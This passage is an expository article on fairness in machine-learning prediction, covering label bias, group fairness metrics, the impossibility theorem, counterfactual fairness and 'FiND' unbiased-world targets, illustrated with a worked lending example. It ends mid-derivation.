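# Ideal Unbiased Worlds as Targets for Fair Machine Learning

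## Biased data and the idea of an unbiased world

Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies prediction systems that treat people worse because of their race, sex or a similar trait. Prediction systems help lenders decide who gets credit, employers whom to interview and courts whom to release before trial. They find patterns in records of past cases. Lending, hiring and pretrial release all have a history of discrimination, so a system that reproduces the patterns well will also reproduce the discrimination.

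One response to biased data is to imagine an ideal world without that bias and judge a system by how well it would do there. Researchers have built such worlds in several ways. Much of the difficulty arises because "bias" covers at least two different faults, and removing one leads to a different world from removing the other.

### Learning from recorded outcomes

A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay might use a file on past borrowers. Each row holds features X, such as income, postcode and employment history, and a label Y, the outcome recorded in the file (1 for repaid, 0 for default). A classifier is a rule that turns features into a prediction Ŷ. A learning algorithm searches for a rule whose predictions match the labels as often as possible, and accuracy is the share that match. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *Classification*,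 give the most accurate possible rule, which predicts 1 for a person with features x when P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of a positive label given those features, is above one half, and 0 otherwise. In practice, an algorithm often estimates that probability first, as a risk score, and then applies the cutoff.

Accuracy depends only on the recorded label. Suppose the past borrowers fall into two groups of 1,000, defined by a protected attribute A, a trait such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. Both groups have the same spread of underlying ability, the skill with money that leads to repayment when circumstances are equal. The file shows 600 repaid loans in group 1 and 400 in group 2, so the recorded repayment rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that the bank has no other useful information. The most accurate rule then accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone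 in group 2. It matches the recorded outcome for 1,200 of the 2,000 borrowers, an accuracy of 0.6, while accepting everyone gives only 0.5. If discrimination caused group 2's lower rate, a bank that maximizes accuracy on this file will continue the discrimination.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. The German credit dataset, a common test case, labels 73 percent of people over 25 as good risks, compared with 58 percent of those aged 25 or younger, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025).

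Deleting the column for A does little good. Many features correlate slightly with a trait like sex, and together they can predict it accurately. The textbook's example is a person's browsing history. A classifier trained without A can therefore end up practically the same as one trained with it. Features that stand in for the protected attribute in this way are called proxies.

### Three group metrics

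Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of whether a classifier treats groups alike, and most are relatives of three. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same label. Those who repaid should have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and so should those who defaulted:

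P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration swaps prediction and outcome. With S for the risk score, people who have the same score should have the same rate of positive outcomes whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2)

A stricter form also requires this rate to equal s, so that 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 repay.

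The bank's rule violates demographic parity as much as a rule can, since it accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2. It also violates equalized odds, because it rejects all 400 members of group 2 who repaid. Yet the scores behind it, 0.6 for everyone in group 1 and 0.4 for everyone in group 2, are perfectly calibrated. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores as long as the features reveal group membership. *Classification* gives the example of a standard model trained to predict income from census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any fairness step, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of the bias in its data.

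Equalized odds and calibration are both defined using the label Y, so errors in the labels carry over into the metrics. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that fairness criteria differ considerably in how robust they are to flawed data, and that naively imposing one on such data can make unfairness worse.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its defenders answered, also correctly, that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

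Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts between fairness criteria are almost unavoidable. They considered strict calibration and two balance conditions, which extend equalized odds from yes-or-no predictions to scores. One balance condition requires people with the positive outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for people with the negative outcome. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the positive outcome.

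The loan numbers show why. Let p be the average score of people who repaid and d the average score of people who defaulted, each the same in both groups, as balance requires. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, which gives one equation for each group:

0.6p + 0.4d = 0.6

0.4p + 0.6d = 0.4

The only solution is p = 1 and d = 0, which is perfect prediction, with every repayer scoring 1 and every defaulter 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have other solutions. The simplest gives everybody the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless to a lender. Equal base rates therefore make the conditions compatible but don't ensure that any particular model meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect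 or base rates are close to equal.

No imperfect score can pass on the bank's file, but one could in a world where both groups repaid at the same rate. This is one reason an ideal world appeals to people who work on fairness.

### Two stories behind the same file

Whether this is the right world to imagine depends on where the 0.4 came from. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. Past injustice makes the world as it is differ from the world as it should be, which they call societal bias, while measurement error and unrepresentative sampling make the data differ from the world as it is, which they call statistical bias. Either kind of bias could have produced the bank's numbers.

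Begin with a distorted record. Suppose that 600 people in each group really repaid. Bank staff, however, wrote off group 2 accounts as defaults after a late payment that the borrower later made good, and let the same lateness pass in group 1. A third of group 2's repaid loans, 200 of them, went into the file as defaults. (The file alone does not fix the true rate. It could be 0.5 in both groups, with 100 repayments lost in group 2 and 100 defaults excused in group 1.)

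Label bias occurs when recorded outcomes differ from true ones in a way that depends on the protected attribute. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US health care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as its label for how much care the patient needed. Less money had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. According to the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, a biased label is certain to bias the predictions relative to what the designer meant to predict, whereas a biased feature might not.

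A dataset can also mislead because of who gets into it, even if every row is correct. In selection bias, a person's chance of entering the dataset depends on the protected attribute together with the outcome or other features. Lenders face a version of this because they find out whether someone repays only if they have lent to that person. Favier and colleagues suspect selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its risk model drew on a dataset that relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people who had done the same thing.

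Suppose instead that the file is accurate and the world is unjust. Only 400 members of group 2 repaid. Past discrimination by employers has lowered the group's pay, and some members who would have repaid on a fair wage could not repay on their actual wage. Better record-keeping would not help, because the records are already accurate. Mitchell and colleagues discuss nearly the same case. Accurate income data from a society that underpays women contain no statistical bias, but a lender who relies on them may still perpetuate the inequality.

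Common usage does not separate the two faults. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), lists "unjust" and "inaccurate" side by side in a single definition. The faults often occur together. For example, heavier policing of people of colour is unjust and also makes arrest counts a poor measure of crime. But they call for different repairs. If the record is distorted, the unbiased world is the actual world recorded correctly, so 200 entries in a file change but nobody's pay or conduct does. If the world is unjust, the unbiased world has a different labour market, in which 200 people who actually defaulted repay their loans. Both imagined worlds have a repayment rate of 0.6 in each group, but a bank that lends to those 200 people gets its money back in the first case and, at their present wages, loses it in the second.

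### Causal graphs and structural causal models

The group metrics cannot separate the two stories. They depend only on the protected attribute, the label and the prediction, and those columns are identical in both. Telling the stories apart takes assumptions about what causes what, and researchers write these down as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For the loan, let W be pay, T true repayment and Y recorded repayment:

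A → W → T → Y

A → Y

The arrow from A to W represents discrimination in pay, and the direct arrow from A to Y represents discrimination in record-keeping. The unjust world has only the first arrow, and the distorted record has only the second.

A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, define it as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors with a probability distribution, and one function per observed variable that computes it from its causes and the background factors. In the unjust world, let ability U be a background factor spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and measure pay as a share of the fair wage. The model could then be:

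W = 1 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2

T = 1 if U + W is greater than 1.4, and 0 otherwise

Y = T

Members of group 1 repay if their ability is above 0.4, and 60 percent of them do. Members of group 2 need an ability above 0.6, so 40 percent repay. In the distorted record, W is 1 for everybody, the equation for T is unchanged, and Y equals T except that a random third of group 2's repayments are recorded as defaults.

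An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(W = 1) means everyone receives the fair wage, whatever the old equation for pay would have given them. In the unjust-world model, this raises group 2's repayment rate to 0.6, so one can calculate the unbiased world. In the distorted-record model, the same intervention has no effect, and one must instead replace the equation for Y with Y = T.

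The equations can also be used to work out what would have happened to an individual under different conditions. For example, a member of group 2 with ability 0.5 defaulted, but would have repaid on a fair wage. Counterfactual fairness uses this kind of reasoning. It requires that the prediction for a person would be the same had their protected attribute been different. This reasoning assumes that the equations are right, and Tang and colleagues call full knowledge of them "a rather strong assumption". The equations in the loan example are true by stipulation, but a real bank would have to justify the ones it used.

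### Target and yardstick

A developer can take an ideal world as the target and try to build a model that makes the right predictions there, even though the training data come from the real world. The target distribution, which is the probability distribution on which the model should do well, then differs from the one that produced the training data. Favier and colleagues take this approach, treating fairness as accuracy in a fair world that nobody can observe. They ask which training methods can recover the right model for that world from biased data.

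An unbiased world can also serve as a standard for evaluating a model, however the model was built. With the distorted record, the rule that refuses all of group 2 agrees with the record 60 percent of the time but with the true outcomes only 50 percent of the time. The rule that accepts everyone agrees with the record 50 percent of the time and with the true outcomes 60 percent of the time, so evaluating on the record favors the less accurate rule. Experiments on larger datasets have looked for the same reversal. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately biased training data, by flipping the disadvantaged group's positive labels or removing its members, and then tested the resulting models on data they had not altered. Label bias proved more critical than underrepresentation. However, the test data was free only of the bias they had added, since its labels came from the original records. In one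 dataset those records concern reoffending, and the researchers themselves say that policing skews them.

The two uses agree when the record is distorted, since the 200 misrecorded people do repay, but they can differ when the world itself is unjust. A regulator could compare the bank's decisions with those it would make in a world of equal pay, and count the 200 people who defaulted only because of their wages, without asking the bank to lend as though they earned more. A bank that took the equal-pay world as its target would make those loans, and the borrowers would have to repay them out of their actual wages.

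## Counterfactual fairness: the same decision had the person belonged to another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the requirement that a person's prediction be the same had they belonged to another group, and defined it for structural causal models. In a follow-up with slightly simpler notation, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, write the condition as:

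P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

This equality must hold for all features x, attribute values a and possible predictions y, and for every other value a′ that the attribute can take. Ŷ(a) is the prediction when A keeps its actual value. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction after an intervention sets A to a′ and the change carries through to everything A affects. Both sides condition on the same facts because they concern one person, who actually has features x and attribute a. The condition uses probabilities because those facts may be compatible with several values of the background factors U. If they fix U exactly and the predictor adds no randomness, the two predictions must be equal.

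### Computing the counterfactual

Suppose an employer uses a test on which one group loses five points for reasons unrelated to the job. Let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, let U be skill, and let the recorded score be:

X = U − 5A

An applicant from the penalized group scores 70. Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which here gives the score the applicant would have had in the other group:

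1. Abduction infers the background factors from the observed facts. Since 70 = U − 5, the applicant's skill is 75.
2. Action replaces the equation for the attribute with the new value, A = 0.
3. Prediction recomputes whatever depends on the attribute while keeping U at 75. The new score is 75 − 0 = 75.

If the employer hires everyone with a recorded score X of at least 72, it rejects this applicant but would have hired them had they belonged to the other group, so the rule fails counterfactual fairness. A rule that hires everyone with a skill of at least 72 satisfies it, because the applicant's skill is 75 in either group.

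The employer cannot observe skill directly but can calculate it as X + 5A, which adds five points to the penalized group's scores. The rule that passes therefore uses the protected attribute, while the one that ignores it fails. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by car color alone will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both color and race separates the two reasons for buying a red car, and its predictions are counterfactually fair.

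Adding race to the regression works in this example only because race has no effect on accidents. In another example, social discrimination affects how well graduates do after university. A regression that includes gender will reproduce the effect of that discrimination, so its predictions will not be counterfactually fair.

### Non-descendants of the protected attribute

In a causal graph, the descendants of A are the variables reached by following the arrows from A. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor computed only from non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. Changing A affects only A and its descendants, so a predictor that uses only other variables gives the same result. In the hiring example, X is a descendant of A and U is not.

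The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula X + 5A uses X, a descendant of A, but is still counterfactually fair because the effect of A through X cancels the effect of the 5A term.

A predictor can be counterfactually fair but useless, because the definition does not require accuracy. An employer who rejects everybody satisfies it, as does one who tosses a coin. Kusner and colleagues bring in accuracy separately. Their method restricts the inputs to background factors and observed non-descendants of A, then fits the predictor that best matches the recorded labels.

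Such inputs are hard to find because few variables in a typical dataset are non-descendants of race or sex, which are fixed early and affect much of what comes later. The modeler can instead assume an unobserved background factor and estimate it from the data. A stronger assumption is that each feature equals an effect of the protected attribute plus an independent remainder, which the modeler can then use as the input.

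### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried both approaches on an older survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from race, sex, college grades and entrance exam score. They believed that race and sex had biased all three academic measures, so a counterfactually fair predictor could not use any observed feature as an input.

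The researchers trained on 80 percent of the students and tested on the rest, using root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a prediction's mistakes. A model with every feature had an error of 0.873, and one without race and sex had 0.894. A third model, based on a postulated background factor called knowledge that is independent of race and sex and influences all three academic measures, had an error of 0.929. The fourth used remainders, the part of a student's college grades and exam score that race and sex did not predict, and had an error of 0.918. The last two models, which are counterfactually fair, had errors 5 to 6 percent larger than the model with every feature. But these errors are distances from first-year grades, which the researchers considered biased, so a model that correctly predicted unbiased grades could also have done worse on this test.

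To check the first two models for counterfactual fairness, the researchers simulated students with their actual race and sex and with altered ones. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, though less for the model that did not use race and sex as inputs. Changing sex made little difference, because the estimated effect of sex on college grades and exam scores was very weak.

The simulation assumed that the knowledge model was true, so it could not test that assumption. If unequal schooling affects what students know by the time they apply, knowledge is a causal descendant of race, and a predictor built on it is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues defend the design as normal practice for causal methods, which tests how an algorithm behaves on limited data when its assumptions hold. They also acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not generally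 confirm the model's equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

### Two comparators

Lawyers often test for discrimination by comparing the complainant with a similar person from another group, called the comparator. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two kinds. A ceteris paribus ("all else being equal") comparator differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. A mutatis mutandis ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator has the features the complainant would have had without the effects of the attribute.

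In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, who has published 12 papers. Mike, who also has 12 papers, was denied tenure too, so comparing the two suggests no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If this penalty is six papers, the right comparison is with Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure. Counterfactual fairness makes this second kind of comparison, so it compares the applicant who scored 70 on the employer's test with someone in the other group who scored 75.

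The choice between the ceteris paribus and mutatis mutandis methods can change the result a great deal. Alvarez and Ruggieri applied an invented admissions rule, based only on college grades and exam scores, to the same law-school data. They compared each non-white applicant's neighbors in the data with white applicants chosen by one of the two methods. With groups of 25 neighbors, the ceteris paribus method flagged 40 cases of possible racial discrimination, about 1 percent of non-white applicants, and the mutatis mutandis method flagged 296, about 8 percent. With groups of 500, the counts were 108 and 605. The methods differed much less for sex, with 117 and 106 cases at the smaller size and 492 and 605 at the larger. Since the rule didn't use race, a white applicant with exactly the same grades and exam scores would have received the same decision. The few racial cases that the ceteris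 paribus method flagged must therefore come from inexact matches.

US employment law has a similar idea called but-for causation, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about workers fired for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court majority explained that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An outcome can have several such causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal, each may be a but-for cause of the crash. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed.

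Krishnamurthi and Salib, in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, apply the test to Gerald Bostock, a man attracted to men. If only his sex changes, he becomes a woman attracted to men, and the majority reasoned that an employer would not have objected to that attraction in a woman. This is a ceteris paribus comparison because the attraction to men stays fixed. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* interprets the US requirement of a "similarly situated" comparator in the same way, though courts have struggled to say how similar the two people must be.

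A hiring rule can pass a test that changes only an applicant's group, keeping the recorded score fixed, but fail counterfactual fairness, or the reverse. An employer who hires applicants with recorded scores of at least 72 passes the first test, because an applicant with a score of 70 is rejected in either group. The employer fails counterfactual fairness if one group's scores carry a five-point penalty, because an applicant from that group who scored 70 would have scored 75 in the other group and been hired. An employer who adds five points to the penalized group's scores before applying the cutoff is counterfactually fair but fails the first test, because an applicant with a recorded score of 70 is hired from that group and rejected from the other.

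The law covers neutral-looking rules that disadvantage a group under a separate category, which Alvarez and Ruggieri identify as indirect discrimination in the EU and disparate impact in the US. In the EU, a defendant can justify such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate goal through proportionate means.

### One person changes group and society stays the same

The counterfactual world contains all the discrimination of the actual world, so it is not a fair one. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, describe it as a nearby world with the same causal structure that differs only in one person's group and the consequences of that change. In their example, a company brings in machinery that only people at least 1.75 meters tall can operate, which forces many women out of their jobs. To determine whether a particular woman would have kept her job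 had she been a man, we change her sex and let her height change with it, but leave the influence of sex on height as it is.

In the unjust lending world of the previous section, for example, the underpaid borrower with an ability of 0.5 would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, though employers would still have underpaid the rest of their old group. A well-paid borrower of the same ability would have been paid less and defaulted had they belonged to the underpaid group.

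Counterfactual fairness requires the bank to make the same decision about such a borrower in either group, but it does not determine which decision. Suppose the bank could measure ability. It could lend to everyone above 0.4, the right cutoff for people on full pay, or to everyone above 0.6, the right cutoff for the underpaid. Both rules are counterfactually fair, and each matches 1,800 of the 2,000 recorded outcomes, so fitting to the labels gives no reason to prefer either. If one group were larger, the cutoff that is right for that group would fit better. A world of equal pay, where the protected attribute has no effect on anyone's outcome, is a different standard. In that world, 0.4 is the right cutoff whatever the size of the groups.

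In their 2018 paper, Kusner and colleagues accept that counterfactual fairness addresses injustice only indirectly. The protected attribute may still cause defaults even though it no longer influences predictions of default. They hope that fairer predictions will weaken the attribute's effect on defaults over time.

### When group membership is relevant

Counterfactual fairness may not be necessary for a prediction to be fair. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, imagines a transport department that measures people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates and decides who gets a license. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability and, as a disability, is a protected attribute. An applicant with this impairment would have received a different prediction without it, so the system violates counterfactual fairness, yet it seems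 fair to base the prediction on driving ability.

Beigang argues that the criterion does not separate wrongful from permissible discrimination. Following the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, Beigang holds that discrimination can be wrongful because it fails to treat someone as an individual. For example, a landlord who assumes from an applicant's religion that they will not pay the rent, despite their secure job and good references, gives group membership more weight than its relevance justifies.

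The proposed replacement, causal relevance fairness, limits the attribute's effect on the prediction to its effect on the outcome:

effect of A on Ŷ ≤ effect of A on Y

Each effect is the probability of the result with the attribute minus the probability without it, for a person with given features. If an impairment raises someone's chance of an accident by 20 percentage points, it may raise the predicted chance by up to 20 points. Beigang compares the two criteria in five situations:

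| What the attribute affects | Example | Counterfactual fairness | Causal relevance fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction only | Predicting reoffending from ethnicity | Violated | Violated |
| The prediction more than the outcome | Exaggerating the effect of a learning disability on a student's performance | Violated | Violated |
| The prediction no more than the outcome | Visual impairment and accident risk | Violated | Satisfied |
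| The outcome only | Some affirmative action | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Neither | Leaving ethnicity out of a credit prediction | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The last example assumes that ethnicity has no effect on whether people repay, but in the unjust lending world group membership does have an effect. A bank that refuses an underpaid borrower with an ability of 0.5 correctly predicts default, so it satisfies causal relevance fairness. The modification therefore solves the driving case but allows the bank to pass on the effects of wage discrimination, because it only rules out exaggerating a group difference, even when the difference itself is unjust.

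Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that can distinguish the two cases by blocking only those causal paths from the attribute that the modeler considers unfair. They illustrate it with a simplified version of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply for more competitive courses. If applicants chose their own courses, the university may let that choice influence admission, but it may not penalize women directly. The test changes the applicant's sex and holds the choice of course at its actual value. Similarly, a transport department could hold driving ability fixed, while a bank would let pay change with the attribute. Both verdicts then seem right, but they depend on a moral judgment about each path that cannot come from the causal model.

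### Equality of opportunity

Kusner and colleagues worry about a world that penalizes people for things outside their control, so counterfactual fairness has a natural egalitarian reading. Substantive equality of opportunity requires that jobs and places go to the best qualified and that everyone has had a sufficient chance to become qualified. Luck egalitarianism goes further and objects to anyone being worse off because of bad luck they did not choose. A predictor that discounts the effects of race or sex removes some unchosen disadvantages, but only those that come from the attributes listed as protected.

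Critics have constructed cases in which the criterion conflicts with these ideals, and Loi and colleagues respond to several of them. In one, a company that needs a Spanish speaker sets a language test. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails it. He would probably have passed had he been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness, although it seems a fair way to fill the job. In another, a law school admits applicants who have taken a pre-law course, which only one of two local colleges offers. Group membership does not influence which college people attend, so the rule is counterfactually fair, even though students at the other college never had the chance to qualify.

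Loi and colleagues accept that these cases defeat counterfactual fairness as a definition of fairness, but they defend the narrower claim that a process discriminates against someone only if that person would have had a different chance of the same treatment in another socially significant group. This condition is not sufficient for discrimination, since the Spanish test meets it without being discriminatory. The law school's rule may be unfair without being discriminatory.

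Loi and colleagues consider a harder case, a hypothetical parole tool that predicts reoffending from two traits, neither of which is influenced by race. Because the police monitor some schools more than others, everyone the tool assesses who has one of those traits is black. The tool then labels innocent black people high-risk more often than innocent white people, which looks like discrimination even though the tool appears to be counterfactually fair. Loi and colleagues answer that the verdict depends on why the police chose those schools. If the reason was racism, they argue, race did influence the predictions by affecting who entered the data, and the tool appears to pass the test only because its causal model omits how the data was collected. If the pattern arose by chance, they conclude that the tool may be unfair but does not discriminate.

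## A world where the protected attribute has no effect

*What is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2025) defines a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world as one in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. Everyone stays in their own group, whereas counterfactual fairness moves one person into another group and leaves the discrimination in place. In the loan example, where one group of borrowers is underpaid, the FiND world is one in which employers pay both groups alike.

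### From Aristotle's rule to the FiND world

The argument for this world starts from the rule in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* that a treatment is fair if it treats equals equally and unequals unequally. Applying the rule requires specifying what people must be equal in, which depends on the task. When a bank decides on a loan, for example, the applicant's income matters but their height does not. Bothmann and colleagues call the relevant quantity task-specific merit, their version of Aristotle's worthiness. In lending, it is the applicant's probability of repaying, given everything about them, whether or not the bank can measure it.

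A companion paper by Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, writes the rule as an equation. The treatment t of person i is fair if and only if

t(i) = s(m(i))

Here m is the person's merit and s is a treatment function that applies to everybody. A bank might choose an s that grants a loan whenever m is above 0.55, or one that lowers the interest rate as m rises. Both treat people of equal merit equally, but they differ in how they treat people of unequal merit.

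Anyone who applies the framework has to answer three normative questions:

1. What counts as merit for this task?
2. How should treatment depend on merit?
3. Which attributes are protected?

Data cannot settle any of these questions, and the answer to the third changes how the first applies. If no attribute is protected, a person's merit is their probability of repaying in the actual world. If gender is protected, laws and social norms forbid treating people differently because of it, so Bothmann and colleagues count two people as equals if they differ only in gender and its effects. Those two people may have different chances of repaying in the actual world because of gender, so merit is instead measured by the probability that each would repay in the FiND world.

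The step from "gender" to "gender and its effects" is the most disputable part of this argument. Someone could accept Aristotle's rule and agree that gender is protected, but still believe that some differences gender helps to cause are genuine differences in merit.

### Descriptively and normatively unfair treatment

The framework separates two ways of treating people unfairly. The first, descriptive unfairness, occurs when a model gets people's merit wrong. To avoid it, the model must be individually well-calibrated, meaning that each person's predicted probability matches their own true probability, up to some tolerable error. Ordinary calibration is much weaker because it concerns averages over everyone with the same score. The bank's score of 0.6 for all of group 1 passes that test. But in the loan model, a member of group 1 with an ability of 0.9 is certain to repay, and one with an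 ability of 0.1 is certain to default. The bank treats them the same although they differ in merit, and the protected attribute plays no part in this unfairness because both belong to the same group.

Treatment is normatively unfair when it rests on merit measured in the real world rather than in a world where the protected attribute has no effect. Suppose the bank learns everyone's ability and pay, and predicts repayment perfectly. It refuses a loan to the group 2 borrower with an ability of 0.5, who would default at present wages. The bank has made no descriptive error, but its decision is normatively unfair if that borrower would have repaid on group 1's wage.

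### Removing the effect or changing the group

The FiND world removes the arrows in a causal graph that lead from A to the outcome and leaves each person's value of A unchanged, whereas counterfactual fairness keeps every arrow and changes one person's value of A. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker use the German credit data as an example, with a graph in which gender affects the amount people ask to borrow, their savings and their credit risk. To build the FiND world, they change those three quantities for each woman but not her gender or age. They consider this an advantage because nobody has to imagine what it would mean for a particular woman to have been a man.

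The borrowers with an ability of 0.5 show how the imagined worlds differ. They repay at group 1's full wage and default at group 2's lower one:

| Borrower's actual group | Actual world | Borrower changes group | Group has no effect, everyone on group 1's wage | Group has no effect, everyone on group 2's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Repays | Defaults | Repays | Defaults |
| Group 2 | Defaults | Repays | Repays | Defaults |

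If two borrowers differ only by group and receive different outcomes, changing each borrower's group swaps the outcomes, so the groups remain unequal. Removing the group's effect gives both borrowers the same outcome, but does not determine which outcome that is.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction stay the same if their protected attribute were different, but Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker point out that a person's predictions in the actual world and the FiND world can differ. Any difference is an estimate of how much discrimination has harmed or helped that person.

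Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, add that the FiND world always satisfies counterfactual fairness. Nothing relevant depends on A there, so changing A does not change any prediction. The reverse does not hold, because a counterfactually fair predictor can still produce different rates of positive predictions across groups, whereas the FiND world has equal base rates by construction.

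The bank's original file shows how much counterfactual fairness leaves open. The bank knows only each borrower's group, so a counterfactually fair prediction must be a single number c for everyone. Half of the 2,000 recorded borrowers repaid, so the average squared error against the labels is

0.5(1 − c)² + 0.5c²

This is smallest at c = 0.5. The best counterfactually fair predictor trained on the actual labels thus gives everyone 0.5.

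A FiND world gives a different prediction. If group 1 is the reference, everyone earns the full wage and the right prediction is 0.6. If group 2 is the reference, everyone earns the lower wage and the right prediction is 0.4. Suppose the bank needs a repayment probability of at least 0.55 to break even. It lends to everyone if it uses the first FiND world and to no one if it uses the second or the best counterfactually fair predictor. All three predictors give both groups the same score, so they are all counterfactually fair, and the criterion gives the bank no reason to prefer one.

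### The choice of reference group

Deleting an arrow does not determine what should replace it. In the loan example, giving all groups the same wage, at any level, removes the effect of group membership on repayment. At 0.9 of the full wage, for instance, only borrowers with ability above 0.5 repay, which is half of each group.

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker narrow the possibilities by preserving ranks. If a woman's loan request is larger than those of 30 percent of women her age, they replace it with the amount that is larger than the requests of 30 percent of men her age. Once men are the reference group, this determines each woman's new value. The same procedure could instead move men's requests to the women's distribution, or move both groups' requests to a distribution in between. The researchers call these choices "equally valid" for removing the effect of gender, and hence for fairness.

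In 1,000 simulated credit datasets where women made up 31 percent of applicants, using women rather than men as the reference group mainly shifted everyone's predicted risk up or down together. Applicants' ranks changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the two choices.

How reassuring this is depends on how the lender uses the predictions. A bank with money for exactly 100 loans can lend to the 100 applicants with the best predictions and get nearly the same list either way. But if a bank uses a fixed break-even point, a shift in the level of the predictions can move many applicants across it, and in the loan example it moves all of them.

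Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker recommend adjusting the smaller group to match the larger one. The groups differed in size, and the method worked slightly less well in the other direction as a result. Choosing the reference group by size is sensible for estimation, but size is a poor guide to which group received the right treatment.

It is also hard to accept that all worlds without group effects are equally valid once we know what the unfair treatment was. In the loan example, discrimination holds group 2 below the fair wage. If everyone earned group 2's wage, group membership would have no effect, but group 1 would be underpaid too. In other cases the disadvantaged group is the better reference. If a university admits the children of its graduates on weaker grades, removing the favor means judging them by the standard that already applies to everyone else. A world without group effects therefore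 meets the formal definition even if no one has reason to want it. Choosing among such worlds requires a separate judgment about how people should have been treated, and that judgment may differ from one variable to the next.

### Removing only some of the paths

An alternative is to imagine a world that removes only the unfair effects of the protected attribute. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) develop this idea by treating discrimination as a path-specific effect, the part of A's influence on the outcome that travels along selected paths in the causal graph. Someone with knowledge of the case first decides which paths are unfair. The method then finds the distribution closest to the observed one, with the constraint that the effect along those paths is zero or within a small permitted range.

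The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z))

Here p is the observed distribution, q is a candidate fair distribution, and the sum runs over every combination z of the variables' values. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q assigns lower probabilities to combinations that are common in the data. Without some requirement that q stay close to p, a world in which nobody repays would qualify as fair, because group membership has no effect there.

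Closeness also removes the need to name a reference group. Suppose the bank considers the whole effect of group membership unfair and applies the method to the two columns of its file, group and repayment. Every candidate distribution must give both groups a common repayment rate r. With equally large groups, the divergence depends on r only through the term

−0.5 log r − 0.5 log(1 − r)

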